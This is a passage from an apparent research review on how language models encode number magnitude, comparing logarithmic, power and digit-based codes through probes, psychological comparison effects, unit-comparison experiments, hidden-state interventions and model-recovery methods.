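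The mixture also affected a practical task in which models had to pick which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration, such as 685 or 791 parts per million for a target of 785. Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube, whose number looked more like the target, 37% of the time, Llama-3.1-70b 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, these error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%. Yet edit distance predicted GPT-4o's similarity ratings better than Llama-3.1-70b's, with an R² of 0.36 against 0.11. A model may therefore use spelling when a question about similarity is vague and ignore it when the question is clearly about quantity.

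### No magnitude code, or one built from digits

The claim that a language model builds a magnitude code from digits is nearly unavoidable if the model reads long numerals in pieces, because it has only those pieces to work from. Digit-shaped errors and accurate digit probes support this claim, but they don't show that the model has only digits and no magnitude code, because a model can represent both digits and an estimate of size. To test for a size estimate, one can write the same value in different ways and look for something in the hidden states that stays the same.

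Scientific notation helps separate digit count from magnitude because numerals of the same length can differ greatly in size. The numerals 5.7 × 10² and 5.7 × 10⁸ are equally long, though one number is a million times the other. The two-notation probe in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* had a median error of 2.3%. Estimates based only on the order of magnitude and the leading digit would have a median error of about 4.5%, so the probe must have used finer information. The study also used a version with up to four random decimal digits added to the numbers, which weakens the link between length and size in ordinary notation too. It found the two versions interchangeable.

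Even so, the probe may not have detected a common scale. Suppose a model records digit count along one direction for ordinary numerals and the exponent along another for scientific notation, and each direction is inactive in the other notation. A probe trained on both notations could then do well by adding the two directions, without a common scale. This would also explain why the probes that Yuchi and colleagues trained on one notation did badly on the other. A better test would be to train a probe on two notations and try it on a third.

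Levy and Geva applied Llama's circular digit probes, trained only on numerals, to the words from "zero" to "fifty". At the best layer, the probes got 35 of the 51 words right (68.6%). The digit code therefore captures more than the written characters. But English number words name the tens and units separately, so a model could translate them piece by piece. The French for 92, "quatre-vingt-douze" (four-twenty-twelve), would be a stricter test because its parts don't match the digits.

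Unfamiliar notation weakens the magnitude component. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 4, the R² of log-linear distance for Llama-3.1-70b fell from 0.78 to 0.34, while the R² of edit distance rose from 0.11 to 0.37. If the model had converted each numeral to its magnitude, whatever its base, before rating it, the change should have made little difference. The result fits a magnitude code that a model builds from digits in familiar notations.

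### Number frequency and efficient coding

Frequency is harder to separate from magnitude, because it may be the reason for a logarithmic code as well as a rival explanation to magnitude. According to efficient coding theory, a system with limited resources should devote most of them to the inputs it meets most often. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, worked this out for a population of noisy neurons, each responding most strongly to a preferred value. They asked how to space the preferred values to transmit as much information as possible, given a fixed number of neurons and a fixed average total firing rate.

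Under their approximations, the best arrangement makes the density of neurons at each value proportional to how often that value occurs. If the frequency of numbers falls as 1/n, the ranges from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 come up equally often, so each gets the same number of neurons. A number's position along the row of neurons then grows as ln n, the integral of 1/n. This logarithmic scale spreads precision evenly over the numbers the system encounters.

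This result depends on the system's goal. Ganguli and Simoncelli also considered a system that minimises a bound on squared error, for which the best density of neurons is proportional to the square root of frequency. The table shows the scale on which the neurons would be evenly spaced under each goal.

| Frequency falls as | Most information | Least squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n^−0.5 | n^0.5 | n^0.75 |
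| n^−0.77 | n^0.23 | n^0.62 |
| n^−1 | log n | n^0.5 |
| n^−2 | n^−1, reversed | log n |

If the goal is to maximize information, the exponent of −0.77 that Cacioli measured in web text gives a power code with an exponent of 0.23. This code puts 10 at 18% of the way along a scale from 1 to 1,000 and 100 at 49%, compared with 33% and 67% for a logarithm. He argues that the theory predicts approximately logarithmic compression for any exponent between −0.5 and −1.5. But at −0.5 it predicts a square root, which compresses too little to fit his distances. The compression he found was also stronger than a power code with an exponent of 0.23 would produce.

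The theory may not apply to language models. Its derivation needs noise and a limited budget, since without them there is no precision to allocate. Language models lack biological limits, so Cacioli uses them to test whether the statistics of text alone can produce a logarithmic code. If they can, some other limit, perhaps in the training process or the size of the network, must replace the neurons' budget. Ganguli and Simoncelli themselves think information transmission is a reasonable goal for early sensory processing but unlikely to explain later, more specialised stages.

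A model could also store a number's frequency, meaning how common it is, instead of its magnitude. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues say that the input vectors for number tokens mainly reflect frequency. Yet Kadlčík and colleagues recovered exact integers from such vectors with near-perfect accuracy. Both can be true if frequency accounts for most of the variation between the vectors and a smaller part of it identifies the number.

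In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli reports that hidden states varied more from sentence to sentence for common numbers than for rare ones. The rank correlation between this variation and log frequency was 0.83 to 0.85 in three models. If the variation is noise, it contradicts efficient coding, which gives common values more precision. It may instead reflect meaning, since a common number like 2 appears in many kinds of context. Because frequency falls as numbers grow, small size would predict the variation about as well as high frequency does. To separate size from frequency, a study would have to compare numbers of similar size and very different frequency, such as 1,000 and 997.

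### Corpus statistics in nine models

Awad and colleagues found a link between training text and the scaling rate index that allows a rough test of the theory. They counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four collections of training text and estimated how steeply frequency fell in each. Among the nine models trained on those collections, the index was higher, meaning less compression, where frequency fell less steeply. Accuracy at comparing numbers, measured from the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, also rose with the index.

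The direction agrees with efficient coding. The theory also predicts that the index should be 10^(1−a) if frequency falls as n^−a and the goal is to maximize information. For Cacioli's web text, this is 1.7. The PCA indices that AlQuabeh and colleagues found, from 0.54 to 1.33, would require a to range from 1.27 down to 0.88. Checking the predicted values would be a much stricter test than checking the direction.

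Neither log frequency nor digit count alone explains why the index should change with the steepness of the frequency distribution. If the leading direction encoded only log frequency, the index would be 1 for any collection of text whose frequencies follow a power law, however steep, because log frequency is then linear in log n. The index would also be 1 if the direction encoded only digit count.

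The small number of independent cases limits this evidence. Nine models trained on four collections provide only four values of steepness, and four values would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. Models trained on the same text are not independent, but even nine independent models would need a correlation of about 0.67 between the index and accuracy to reach the usual 5% threshold. With nine independent models, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.93.

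Awad and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. It makes it plausible that training text influences the index, but more training on large numbers could improve a model's comparisons even if the model doesn't allocate precision efficiently. Training otherwise identical models on text with altered number frequencies would show whether the frequencies themselves change the spacing.

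## Comparison behaviour and interventions on hidden states

A language model may encode magnitude without ever using that encoding, so researchers also study how models compare numbers. They borrowed their methods from psychologists, who have long treated response times in comparison tasks as evidence for a compressed mental scale.

### Distance, size and ratio effects

People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. They compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2, which is the distance effect. The size effect is that, for the same distance, they take longer over larger numbers, such as 8 and 9, than over smaller ones, such as 1 and 2. The ratio effect combines the two: response times fall as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one rises. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*,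 cite a formula that Moyer and Landauer proposed in 1967, in which response time grows in proportion to

log(larger / (larger − smaller)).

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.12 for 1 and 9, 0.69 for 1 and 2, and 2.20 for 8 and 9.

Psychologists read these effects as signs of a mental number line. If people compare numbers by finding their places on a line, close places should be harder to tell apart, which explains the distance effect. The size effect fits a logarithmic line, on which 8 and 9 are closer together than 1 and 2, but it also fits a linear line with scalar variability, where the noise grows in proportion to the number. Both predict the same dependence on the ratio, so even in people these effects don't show that the scale is logarithmic.

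### Similarity in place of response time

A language model has no natural counterpart to human response time. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) therefore assumed that two numbers are harder to compare when the model's hidden states for them are more similar. They measured the cosine similarity between hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits or words, in six models of 110 to 140 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2.

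To test for a distance effect, they averaged the similarities of all pairs at each distance and fitted a straight line to the averages. For the size effect, they averaged the similarities of all pairs with the same smaller number and again fitted a line. For the ratio effect, they fitted a falling exponential curve to similarity as a function of the ratio. They concluded that the models have human-like distance and ratio effects, and a size effect for digits only.

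Other codes would have produced high scores too. The table gives the R² that each fit would have if similarity fell in exact proportion to the distance between two numbers on a given scale. The last row gives the averages that Shah and colleagues found.

| Code | Distance effect | Size effect | Ratio effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Square root | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
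| Logarithmic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Six language models | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The distance fit cannot separate the codes, and the size fit can be misleading. A linear scale has no size effect, because 1 and 2 are as far apart as 8 and 9. But when pairs are grouped by their smaller number, the group for 1 includes pairs up to 8 apart, while the group for 8 contains only the pair 8 and 9. Averaging within these groups makes larger numbers look more similar even on a linear scale. Krajcsi and colleagues avoided this artifact in their human data by leaving out pairs more than 3 apart when they grouped pairs by size.

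Only the ratio fit distinguishes between the codes. The models' average of 0.79 lies between the values for a linear and a square-root code, but anything else that varies between hidden states would lower every code's score, so we can't infer the code from this average.

Shah and colleagues also looked for the scale more directly, using multidimensional scaling to place the nine numbers on a single line so that the distances matched the dissimilarities as closely as possible. The positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with the logarithms of the numbers, whereas nine evenly spaced positions would have had one of 0.95. The number 2 was too far from 1, and 9 was too far from 8. This result supports neither a logarithmic line nor a linear one.

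Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, applied the same three tests to BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, again with the numbers 1 to 9. They placed each number in sentences about quantity, order, comparison and arithmetic. The distance and ratio curves fitted almost perfectly in BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, the two models whose results they present in detail.

A nearly perfect ratio fit is evidence against a linear scale, because 1 and 2 have the same ratio as 4 and 8 but are much closer together. It is weaker evidence about the degree of compression. Hu and colleagues report correlations, and a square-root code would reach a correlation of 0.96 on the ratio curve. The numbers 1 to 9 span less than one power of ten, and over that range a square root and a logarithm have similar shapes.

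The size effect was less regular. In Qwen2.5-Math, it appeared in sentences about greater numbers and the next number, but not in those about smaller numbers and the previous number. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the logic of the task takes priority over general magnitude in the model. The sentences themselves may also have contributed to this pattern. In "A number bigger than two is three", the model has already processed "two" when it reaches "three", so the hidden state for "three" may contain information about "two".

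Even so, the arrangement of the nine numbers hardly changed between tasks. After rotation and rescaling, the average mismatch between two tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when Hu and colleagues shuffled the numbers. The model evidently keeps a stable arrangement, but that stability is compatible with linear, logarithmic or irregular spacing.

### Two separate effects that resemble a ratio effect

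Krajcsi and colleagues argue that people's distance and size effects for written numbers have separate causes. They propose that people store number symbols as linked entries, much as they store words, and that the size effect arises because small numbers are more common and therefore easier to process. The distance effect may come from how strongly people associate each number with "large" or "small". If an experiment presents every pair from 1 to 9 equally often, 9 is the larger number in 100% of its pairs, 8 in 87.5% and 7 in 75%. Someone who learned only these percentages would find 1 and 9 easier to compare than 1 and 2.

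They compared the two accounts using the response times of 18 students. Moyer and Landauer's formula had an R² of 0.884, and a formula that added a distance term to a frequency term had 0.893. Other versions of the two formulas fitted somewhat worse. These fits could hardly have decided between the accounts, because the predictions of the ratio formula and a simple distance-plus-frequency formula correlate at 0.89 in absolute value over these numbers.

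Krajcsi and colleagues then taught students new symbols for 1 to 9 and had them compare the symbols, varying how often each one appeared. When all the symbols appeared equally often, the distance effect remained but the size effect disappeared. When small numbers appeared more often, as in everyday life, both effects were present. A compressed scale should have produced a size effect regardless of frequency. The response times alone would have been weak evidence that the size effect disappeared, because their confidence interval included the effect found for ordinary digits in the first experiment, but the error rates excluded an effect of that size.

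Comparisons of dots seem to work differently. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, found that frequency also changes the size effect for dots, but through a different mechanism, and that most of the evidence on dots still fits a noisy, ratio-based scale. They now count at least three sources of the size effect. Language models learn numbers as symbols, from text in which small numbers are much more common, so the frequency explanation is at least as relevant to them as the compressed-scale explanation.

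### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Similarity between hidden states is only an indirect measure of how a model compares quantities. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested comparison directly by asking seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model that converts both lengths to a common unit should choose 1.2 m, while one that compares only the numerals should choose 110 cm. The questions used units of length and mass, with numerals from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

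To measure how close a comparison is, they used the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities. It splits into a part for the numerals and a part for the units:

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where r is the numeral and s the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute 1.96 and the units −2, for a total of −0.04. The negative sign means that the second quantity is larger.

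Accuracy rose with this log ratio in every model. In one control experiment, it was 75% to 79% when one quantity was less than 1.6 times the other, 92% to 93% for ratios between about 3 and 10, and 100% for ratios between 10 and 100. By the usual reasoning, this ratio effect would suggest that the models convert both quantities to one compressed scale and compare their positions.

Sasaki and colleagues tested that interpretation by predicting how strongly a model preferred one answer. They measured this preference as the average log-probability per token of the first quantity as an answer, minus that of the second. They fitted regressions with different sets of predictors and scored them on new examples. Two of the predictors were signed cues, which record only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. The table gives the R² for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, for all pairs and for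 pairs near the boundary, where the ratio is below about 1.6.

| Predictors | All pairs | Near the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log ratio | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Log of each length in a common unit | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Log differences of numerals and units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Signed cues for numerals and units | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Log ratio, S-shaped transformation | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Log differences, S-shaped transformation | 0.82 | 0.73 |

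Narrowing the range of log ratios can by itself produce the fall from 0.69 to 0.02, so the fall is not evidence against the log ratio. Suppose log ratios are spread evenly from −2 to 2 and explain 69% of the variance in preference, with the same amount of scatter everywhere. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the log ratio has a hundredth of the variance it has over the full range, so it would explain only about 2% of the variance in preference there, with no change in the model.

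The two signed cues predict preferences near the boundary well (0.76), so those preferences are not mostly noise. A straight line is an unfair test of the ratio account, because a model that compared lengths correctly and confidently might switch its preference abruptly at the boundary. The S-shaped transformation allows for this. With it, the log ratio does slightly better than the cues over all pairs, but it still explains only 9% of the variance near the boundary. Sets of predictors that combined the units with the first digit or the number of digits also do poorly there, with an R² of at most 0.19.

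Part of the 0.76 may come from correct comparisons. When both lengths have the same unit, the larger numeral always gives the right answer. When the units differ, they differ at least tenfold, so near the boundary the length with the larger unit must have the smaller numeral. Comparing numerals and units separately can lead to errors on these pairs.

The result held for imperial lengths and for metric masses, but signed cues did worse than the log ratio when lengths mixed metric and imperial units. Across all the mixed-unit pairs, signed cues had an R² of 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the log ratio, and neither predicted preferences near the boundary. The signed cues' poor performance makes sense because a yard is only slightly shorter than a metre, so knowing which unit is larger helps little. Predictors that also recorded roughly how large the differences were reached an R² of 0.85 overall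 and 0.30 near the boundary.

### Ratio effects from combined cues

People also compare parts of numbers separately. *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies* describes the unit-decade compatibility effect in adults, who are slower and make more errors on pairs such as 61 and 29, where the larger number has the smaller last digit, than on pairs such as 69 and 21. Similarly, in *Inhibitory control and decimal number comparison in school-aged children*, children did worse with decimal pairs such as 1.45 and 1.5, where the smaller number has more digits, than with pairs such as 7.45 and 7.55. Judging proportions to place numbers on a line is another strategy that can bend children's responses without a compressed scale.

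Combining cues can produce a ratio effect by itself. Someone comparing metric lengths could choose the larger numeral when the units match and the larger unit when the numerals match. When both differ, the person could choose the length that both cues favour, or guess if the cues conflict. If the numerals are spread evenly on a log scale over the range that Sasaki and colleagues used, and millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres are equally common, this person would be right about 69% of the time for nearly equal lengths, 86% when one length is about 3,000 times the other, and always when it is more than a million times the other. Accuracy rises overall, though not steadily, because the cues conflict less often when the lengths are very different.

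This rule is too crude to describe the language models. When 2 m is compared with 3 cm or with 9,000 cm, the first length has the larger unit and the second has the larger numeral. A rule based on signs alone therefore gives the same answer for both pairs, although the correct answers are opposite. The lengths differ by factors of 67 and 45, a range in which the control experiment found 100% accuracy, so the models must use some information about how much the numerals and units differ. Sasaki and colleagues allow for this by including cues with thresholds, such as whether one numeral is at least ten times the other.

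*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues) found a related problem. When asked questions such as which of two rivers is longer, models often gave answers that contradicted their own numerical knowledge, because other cues influenced the choice.

### Exchanging parts of hidden states

A regression can predict a model's preferences from cues that the model doesn't use. Sasaki and colleagues therefore ran interchange interventions, in which they replaced part of the hidden state for one question with the corresponding part from another and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

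Training produced a rotation of the hidden state that assigned 512 dimensions to the difference between the numerals and another 512 to the difference between the units. The procedure adjusted the rotation over 20,000 examples to make the model's answers match those predicted when both parts were replaced with parts from other questions, and a separate set of 1,000 examples tested it. For example, while the model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, its numeral part might be replaced with the one from a question about 3 mm and 50 km, which contributes log(3/50), or −1.22. Its unit part might be replaced with the one from a question about 7 km and 2 cm, which contributes 5. The sum is positive, so the model should now choose the first quantity, 110 cm.

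At the last token of the second quantity, the answers of Qwen3-4B-Base matched the predictions 88% to 94% of the time in the layers reported, compared with 50% by chance. Sasaki and colleagues also trained rotations for other accounts and tested all the accounts on matched examples. Averaged over three layers, accuracy was 89.1% for numeral and unit differences, 80.8% for two lengths in a common unit, and 77.7% for four separate numerals and units. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers swapped the two source questions or used random rotations.

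These controls show that replacing 1,024 dimensions at random does not steer the answers. The rival accounts are a harder test because rotations were trained for them too. The advantage relevant to how the model compares lengths is therefore about 8 percentage points (89.1% versus 80.8%). The 80.8% accuracy for lengths in a common unit also suggests that the model may represent whole lengths to some extent.

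Sasaki and colleagues likewise caution that their methods measure how well the accounts they considered describe the model, and do not identify a unique mechanism or rule out exact conversion, which could coexist with the cues. Their main regressions are linear and could miss more complex interactions between cues, and their interventions cover only linear subspaces. Their experiments use short answers to single comparisons, whereas a Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly in sample outputs.

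### Use and scale

If changing part of a hidden state changes the answer in a predictable way, information in that part can affect the answer. A fit alone cannot show this. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that probes were accurate even for models that often gave wrong answers, and says that probing shows what a model represents, not whether the model uses it. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues used PLS to find subspaces for numeric properties such as birth years. Intervening in those subspaces changed models' answers to questions about who was born first.

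Such interventions provide much less evidence about the scale. An interchange copies whatever the model has stored, regardless of format. The prediction in Sasaki and colleagues' test depends only on whether the sum of two log differences is above zero, or equivalently whether the product of two ratios is above one, so a model that stored the ratios themselves could pass equally well.

The same limit applies when a researcher pushes a hidden state along a direction that a probe has learned for log n. Suppose the model stores n or its square root, and compares two numbers by subtracting their stored values. These values rise whenever log n rises, so the probe's direction will usually point partly along the direction the model uses. A large enough push therefore makes the smaller number count as the larger one and reverses the answer, as it would with any code that rises steadily with n. Cacioli's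 patching along a log-trained direction changed answers mainly in early layers, which is stronger evidence about where a model uses magnitude than about how it spaces numbers.

The size of the push is more informative. In a logarithmic code, making 10 count as more than 12 takes a push of ln(1.2), or 0.18, and making 100 count as more than 120 takes the same. In a linear code the pushes are 2 and 20, and in a square-root code they are 0.30 and 0.95. Making the numbers ten times as large therefore multiplies the required push by 1 in a logarithmic code, 3.2 in a square-root code and 10 in a linear code, the same values as the scaling rate index. Because this factor depends on the model's answers, it would measure the spacing that the later layers use, not just the spacing in a projection.

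Even this measurement assumes that the later layers compare the two values by subtraction, or by another rule the researcher knows. It also assumes that the push leaves the rest of the hidden state meaningful. If the model compares digits as well as overall size, a push along the size direction would leave the digits unchanged, and the answer would depend on how the model resolves the conflict between size and digits.

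## How to check that a fit comparison can tell formats apart

Researchers can check whether a fit comparison picks the right code by running it on artificial data generated from a code they chose. A real model can't provide this check, because nobody knows in advance which code it uses. If a logarithm fits best even on data generated from a digit code, the same result on a real model is weak evidence that the model uses a logarithmic code.

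In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler name three things that a good fit does not show: how much the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out what the theory could not have fitted, and how likely other outcomes were. Artificial data address the first point directly, because they show which other codes the same curve would have fitted.

### The recovery test

A recovery test has six steps.

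1. Write each candidate as a rule that can produce data, with its noise and readout as well as its stored format.
2. Choose values for its free parameters, such as the exponent of a power code.
3. Generate artificial hidden states for the same numbers, in the same number of sentences, as in the real study.
4. Put them through the real study's averaging, projection and distance measure.
5. Fit every candidate to the result and record which one wins.
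6. Repeat this several hundred times for each candidate and count the wins.

The counts form a table with a row for each true code and a column for each winner. Each row shows how often the comparison identifies that code when it is present. Comparing the win rates within a column shows how strongly a win supports one code over another. If the logarithm wins on 95% of logarithmic datasets but also on 60% of datasets from a digit code, its win on real data raises the odds of a logarithmic code over the digit code by a factor of only 1.6.

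Cohen and Quinlan ran a test of this kind for number lines and found that the log-linear curve fitted both compressive and expansive codes. Cacioli reports part of such a test for language models. His simulations before the study gave at least a 99% chance of detecting logarithmic geometry, but they don't show how often the logarithm would also have fit best on data from a digit code.

Fu and colleagues tested Fourier analysis on an artificial code. Their construction works for any period. For period 10, it splits each number into its last digit r and its count of complete tens m, and places the number at A·r + B·m on a line. With A = 1 and B = 0, the code stores only the last digit. With A = 1 and B = 10, it places 47 at 7 + 40, so it is an ordinary linear code. The total power at period 10 and its harmonics, such as periods 5 and 2, depends only on A, so it is the same for both codes and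 can't show that a code is periodic. Comparing the power at period 10 with the power at neighbouring periods distinguishes the two codes, because the linear code has no peak at 10.

### The margin of a win

A power curve with a free exponent closely approximates a logarithm when the exponent is near zero, and adjusting the exponent slightly lets it fit some of the noise too. It will therefore have a better raw fit than the logarithm on almost every logarithmic dataset. With AIC's penalty for the extra parameter, the power curve scores better on about 16% of large logarithmic datasets, if the exponent can take either sign.

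The parametric bootstrap cross-fitting method, which Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues proposed in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004), also takes account of how much better one candidate fits than the other. The researcher generates many datasets from candidate A, fits both A and B to each, and records the difference in fit, then does the same with datasets from B. The method chooses the candidate whose simulated differences make the difference observed in the real data more likely. If a flexible curve usually fits its rival's data slightly better than the rival does, a slightly better fit to the real data no longer counts as evidence for the flexible curve.

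The answer depends on where the parameters for the artificial data come from. In *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, Schultheis and Naidu (2014) compared fitting each candidate to resampled versions of the real data with drawing parameter values from a range fixed beforehand. They tested both methods on three forgetting curves, two of which have the same number of parameters and so get the same penalty from AIC. Across 54 combinations of conditions, such as the amount of noise and data, only the fixed-range method corrected for flexibility. The method that used the real data rarely did better than choosing the best fit, and often did worse. A likely reason is that a flexible curve fitted to the data will generate similar data even if it is the wrong curve.

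Researchers have to use judgment when they fix the range of exponents for the simulated power codes beforehand. Most of the codes will be easy to tell from a logarithm if the exponents run from 0 to 1, but hardly any will be if they run from 0 to 0.1. Researchers should therefore report the range along with the results.

With three or more candidates, Schultheis and Naidu keep every candidate's fit score for each artificial dataset, because there is no single difference to compare. In the simplest version, they find the ten artificial datasets whose scores most resemble those from the real data and see which candidate produced most of them.

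The method will choose a candidate even if the real scores resemble none of the simulated ones, so the resemblance needs a separate check. In Cacioli's data, the logarithm left more than a tenth of the variation in distances unexplained even in Llama's best layers. The five sentences around each number gave very similar results, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 (it is 1 when the sentence makes no difference). A simulated logarithm with so little variation between sentences would probably fit better, which suggests that the hidden states contain some other structure. A recovery test can show that a format fits worse than expected, but it can't identify a format that nobody has simulated.

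### Three artificial codes

Three made-up codes show how much the choice of numbers matters. The first stores the base-10 logarithm of n. The second stores n to the power 0.3. The third stores the digit count along one direction and the leading digit along a perpendicular one, where a step in the leading digit is a tenth as long as a step in digit count. The table gives the distances between pairs of numbers, scaled so that 1 and 10 are one unit apart. These distances and the recovery rates below come from arithmetic on the three codes, not from a language model.

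| Pair | Logarithm | Power, 0.3 | Digit count and leading digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| 99 and 101 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.28 |
| 101 and 990 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 0.80 |

Powers of ten easily separate the power code from the other two, but they can't separate the logarithm from the digit code, because they all begin with 1. The last two pairs do separate them. On a log scale, 99 and 101 are only 0.009 apart, while 101 and 990 are 0.99 apart. In the digit code, 99 and 101 differ in both features, while 101 and 990 differ only in the leading digit, so 99 and 101 are always further apart, however long the steps are.

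Now suppose that each measured distance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the researcher picks the code with the smallest squared error. The next table shows how often that would be the true code. In the last row, the researcher projects the hidden states onto a line that adds the digit count and the leading digit together, then measures distances along that line instead of between whole hidden states.

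| Distances measured | True code: logarithm | Power, 0.3 | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powers of ten | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| All five pairs | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| All five pairs, after projection | 61% | 100% | 61% |

Halving the error raises the 90% to over 99% but leaves the 50% unchanged, so more precise data can't make up for uninformative numbers. The projection weakens the comparison almost as much as leaving out the two pairs does. On the combined line, the digit code puts 99 and 101 only 0.2 apart but separates 101 and 990 by 0.8, much as a logarithm would. Training a probe to predict log n would favor a combination like this.

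Scatter in whole hidden states also changes the distances between them. Suppose each of a hidden state's 4,096 entries varies independently between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.01. After averaging over five sentences, a perfect logarithmic code would put 99 and 101 about 0.40 apart instead of 0.009, because small differences in thousands of entries add up. A researcher comparing the measured distance with the noise-free prediction might mistake the extra distance for an effect of digit count. Artificial hidden states with the same scatter would show the same inflated distance.

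A real study would need many pairs like these, since 99 and 101 also differ in their last digits and in how common they are. Llama 3 suits the test better than Mistral, because in Mistral the number of tokens would change along with the digit count.

### Predicting numbers outside the fitted range

Recovery tests need no new data from the model. Predicting results for new numbers requires more measurements, but it tests the candidates on data that none of them were fitted to. Busemeyer and Wang (2000) describe the procedure in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*. The researcher estimates each candidate's parameters under one set of conditions, checks that the estimates are precise and that the candidates predict different results under a second set, and then scores those predictions without adjusting the parameters.

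This differs from ordinary cross-validation, which holds back some data from the same conditions. With a large sample, the held-back data look just like the rest, so a flexible curve that fits the rest well will fit the held-back data too.

Busemeyer and Wang demonstrated the difference with simulated choices between gambles. They fitted several models to choices in 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs, then used them to predict choices in 12 conditions with large payoffs. A six-parameter model fitted the first 17 conditions better than a simpler model, with an AIC of 45 against 177. The simpler model had some details wrong but included the principle that governed the choices. Its misfit on the 12 new conditions was 272, compared with 74,216 for the six-parameter model.

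For number codes, the method tests whether the candidate curves include the right one and whether the original range was wide enough to reveal it. Suppose a system stores each number n as n to the power 0.3. A logarithm fitted at 1, 10 and 100 has an R² of 0.96, which many studies would accept. But it predicts 5.3 at 1,000, where the true value is 7.9, and 6.8 at 10,000, where the true value is 15.8.

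Cacioli scored curves on the same numbers used to fit them, as did AlQuabeh and colleagues. Kantamneni and Tegmark came closer to testing prediction when they extended their range past 100, where the first component broke. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested probes on an unfamiliar notation, which is not a test of range.

The method assumes that the parameters stay the same under the new conditions. This was a problem in Kanayet and Opfer's test of the two-segment account, which carried a child's curve unchanged from one number line to another. The assumption is also doubtful for Llama 3 above 999, where numerals take more than one token. A failed prediction there could mean either that the curve was wrong or that the model stores longer numerals differently. The researcher must also keep the projection fixed, because running PCA again on the new numbers could change both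 the direction and the scale. Prediction also can't distinguish codes that have the same values at the new numbers. The logarithm and the digit code in the example above would make the same predictions for every further power of ten.

### Measuring size and discriminability together

Discrimination data alone can't determine the format, so Zhou and colleagues add ratings of intensity. They assume that the average rating follows the average internal value. Under that assumption, the noise equals the slope of the ratings multiplied by the smallest difference a person can detect.

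Suppose that difference is 15% of n. If ratings grow as n^0.3, their slope is 0.3·n^−0.7, and multiplying by 0.15n gives noise of 0.045·n^0.3, which is 0.09 at 10 and 0.36 at 1,000. If ratings grow as ln n, the noise is 0.15 everywhere. Repeated ratings provide a check, because their scatter should vary with n as calculated. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment on loudness in which the scatter stayed roughly proportional to the average rating, as their account predicts for ratings that follow a power law.

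Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and the loudness of noise and of pure tones. They fitted a curve to people's detection thresholds, combined it with a noise model based on sensory neurons, and predicted the ratings well in all five cases. They adjusted three parameters to match the ratings, so the predictions depended partly on the ratings themselves.

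The second measurement has to be an absolute judgment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when people compare large differences, they may in effect be adding up many barely detectable ones. Under Weber's law, that sum is logarithmic whatever the stored format, so these comparisons add nothing to the discrimination data. The similarity ratings Marjieh and colleagues collected from language models are also comparisons. If the models judge similarity by adding up small differences, the good fit of log-linear distance could reflect how well they tell numbers apart rather than how they space them.

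Two language-model studies measured something like both quantities. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* took size estimates and comparisons from the same hidden states. Its size probes can't reveal the model's scale, because they were trained to output log n. Their scatter is also a poor measure of the model's noise, because the model had more precise information about each pair than these probes captured. Another set of probes, trained to read the logarithm of the ratio directly from the end of the question, picked the larger number more accurately than a comparison of the two size estimates did, for every model and at every ratio.

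Cacioli measured the spacing of hidden states and their scatter across sentences in the same models, but the result depends on where he measured the scatter. Along the leading direction in Llama, his exponent implies that the scatter falls by about 73% between 1 and 1,000, which is too fast for Weber's law. Over the whole hidden state, after he removed the average effect of each sentence, the scatter falls by only about 6%. Combined with logarithmic spacing, this smaller fall predicts something very close to Weber's law.

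Llama's answers could help decide which scatter matters. In Cacioli's comparison task, the model's sensitivity at a given ratio varied across five starting sizes, with a standard deviation of 29% of the mean. A useful test would check whether sensitivity rose with size. It would need many more pairs, because with only 50 for each combination of size and ratio, a single accuracy score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. It would also need more than five sentences, because a standard deviation estimated from five values is uncertain by about a third.

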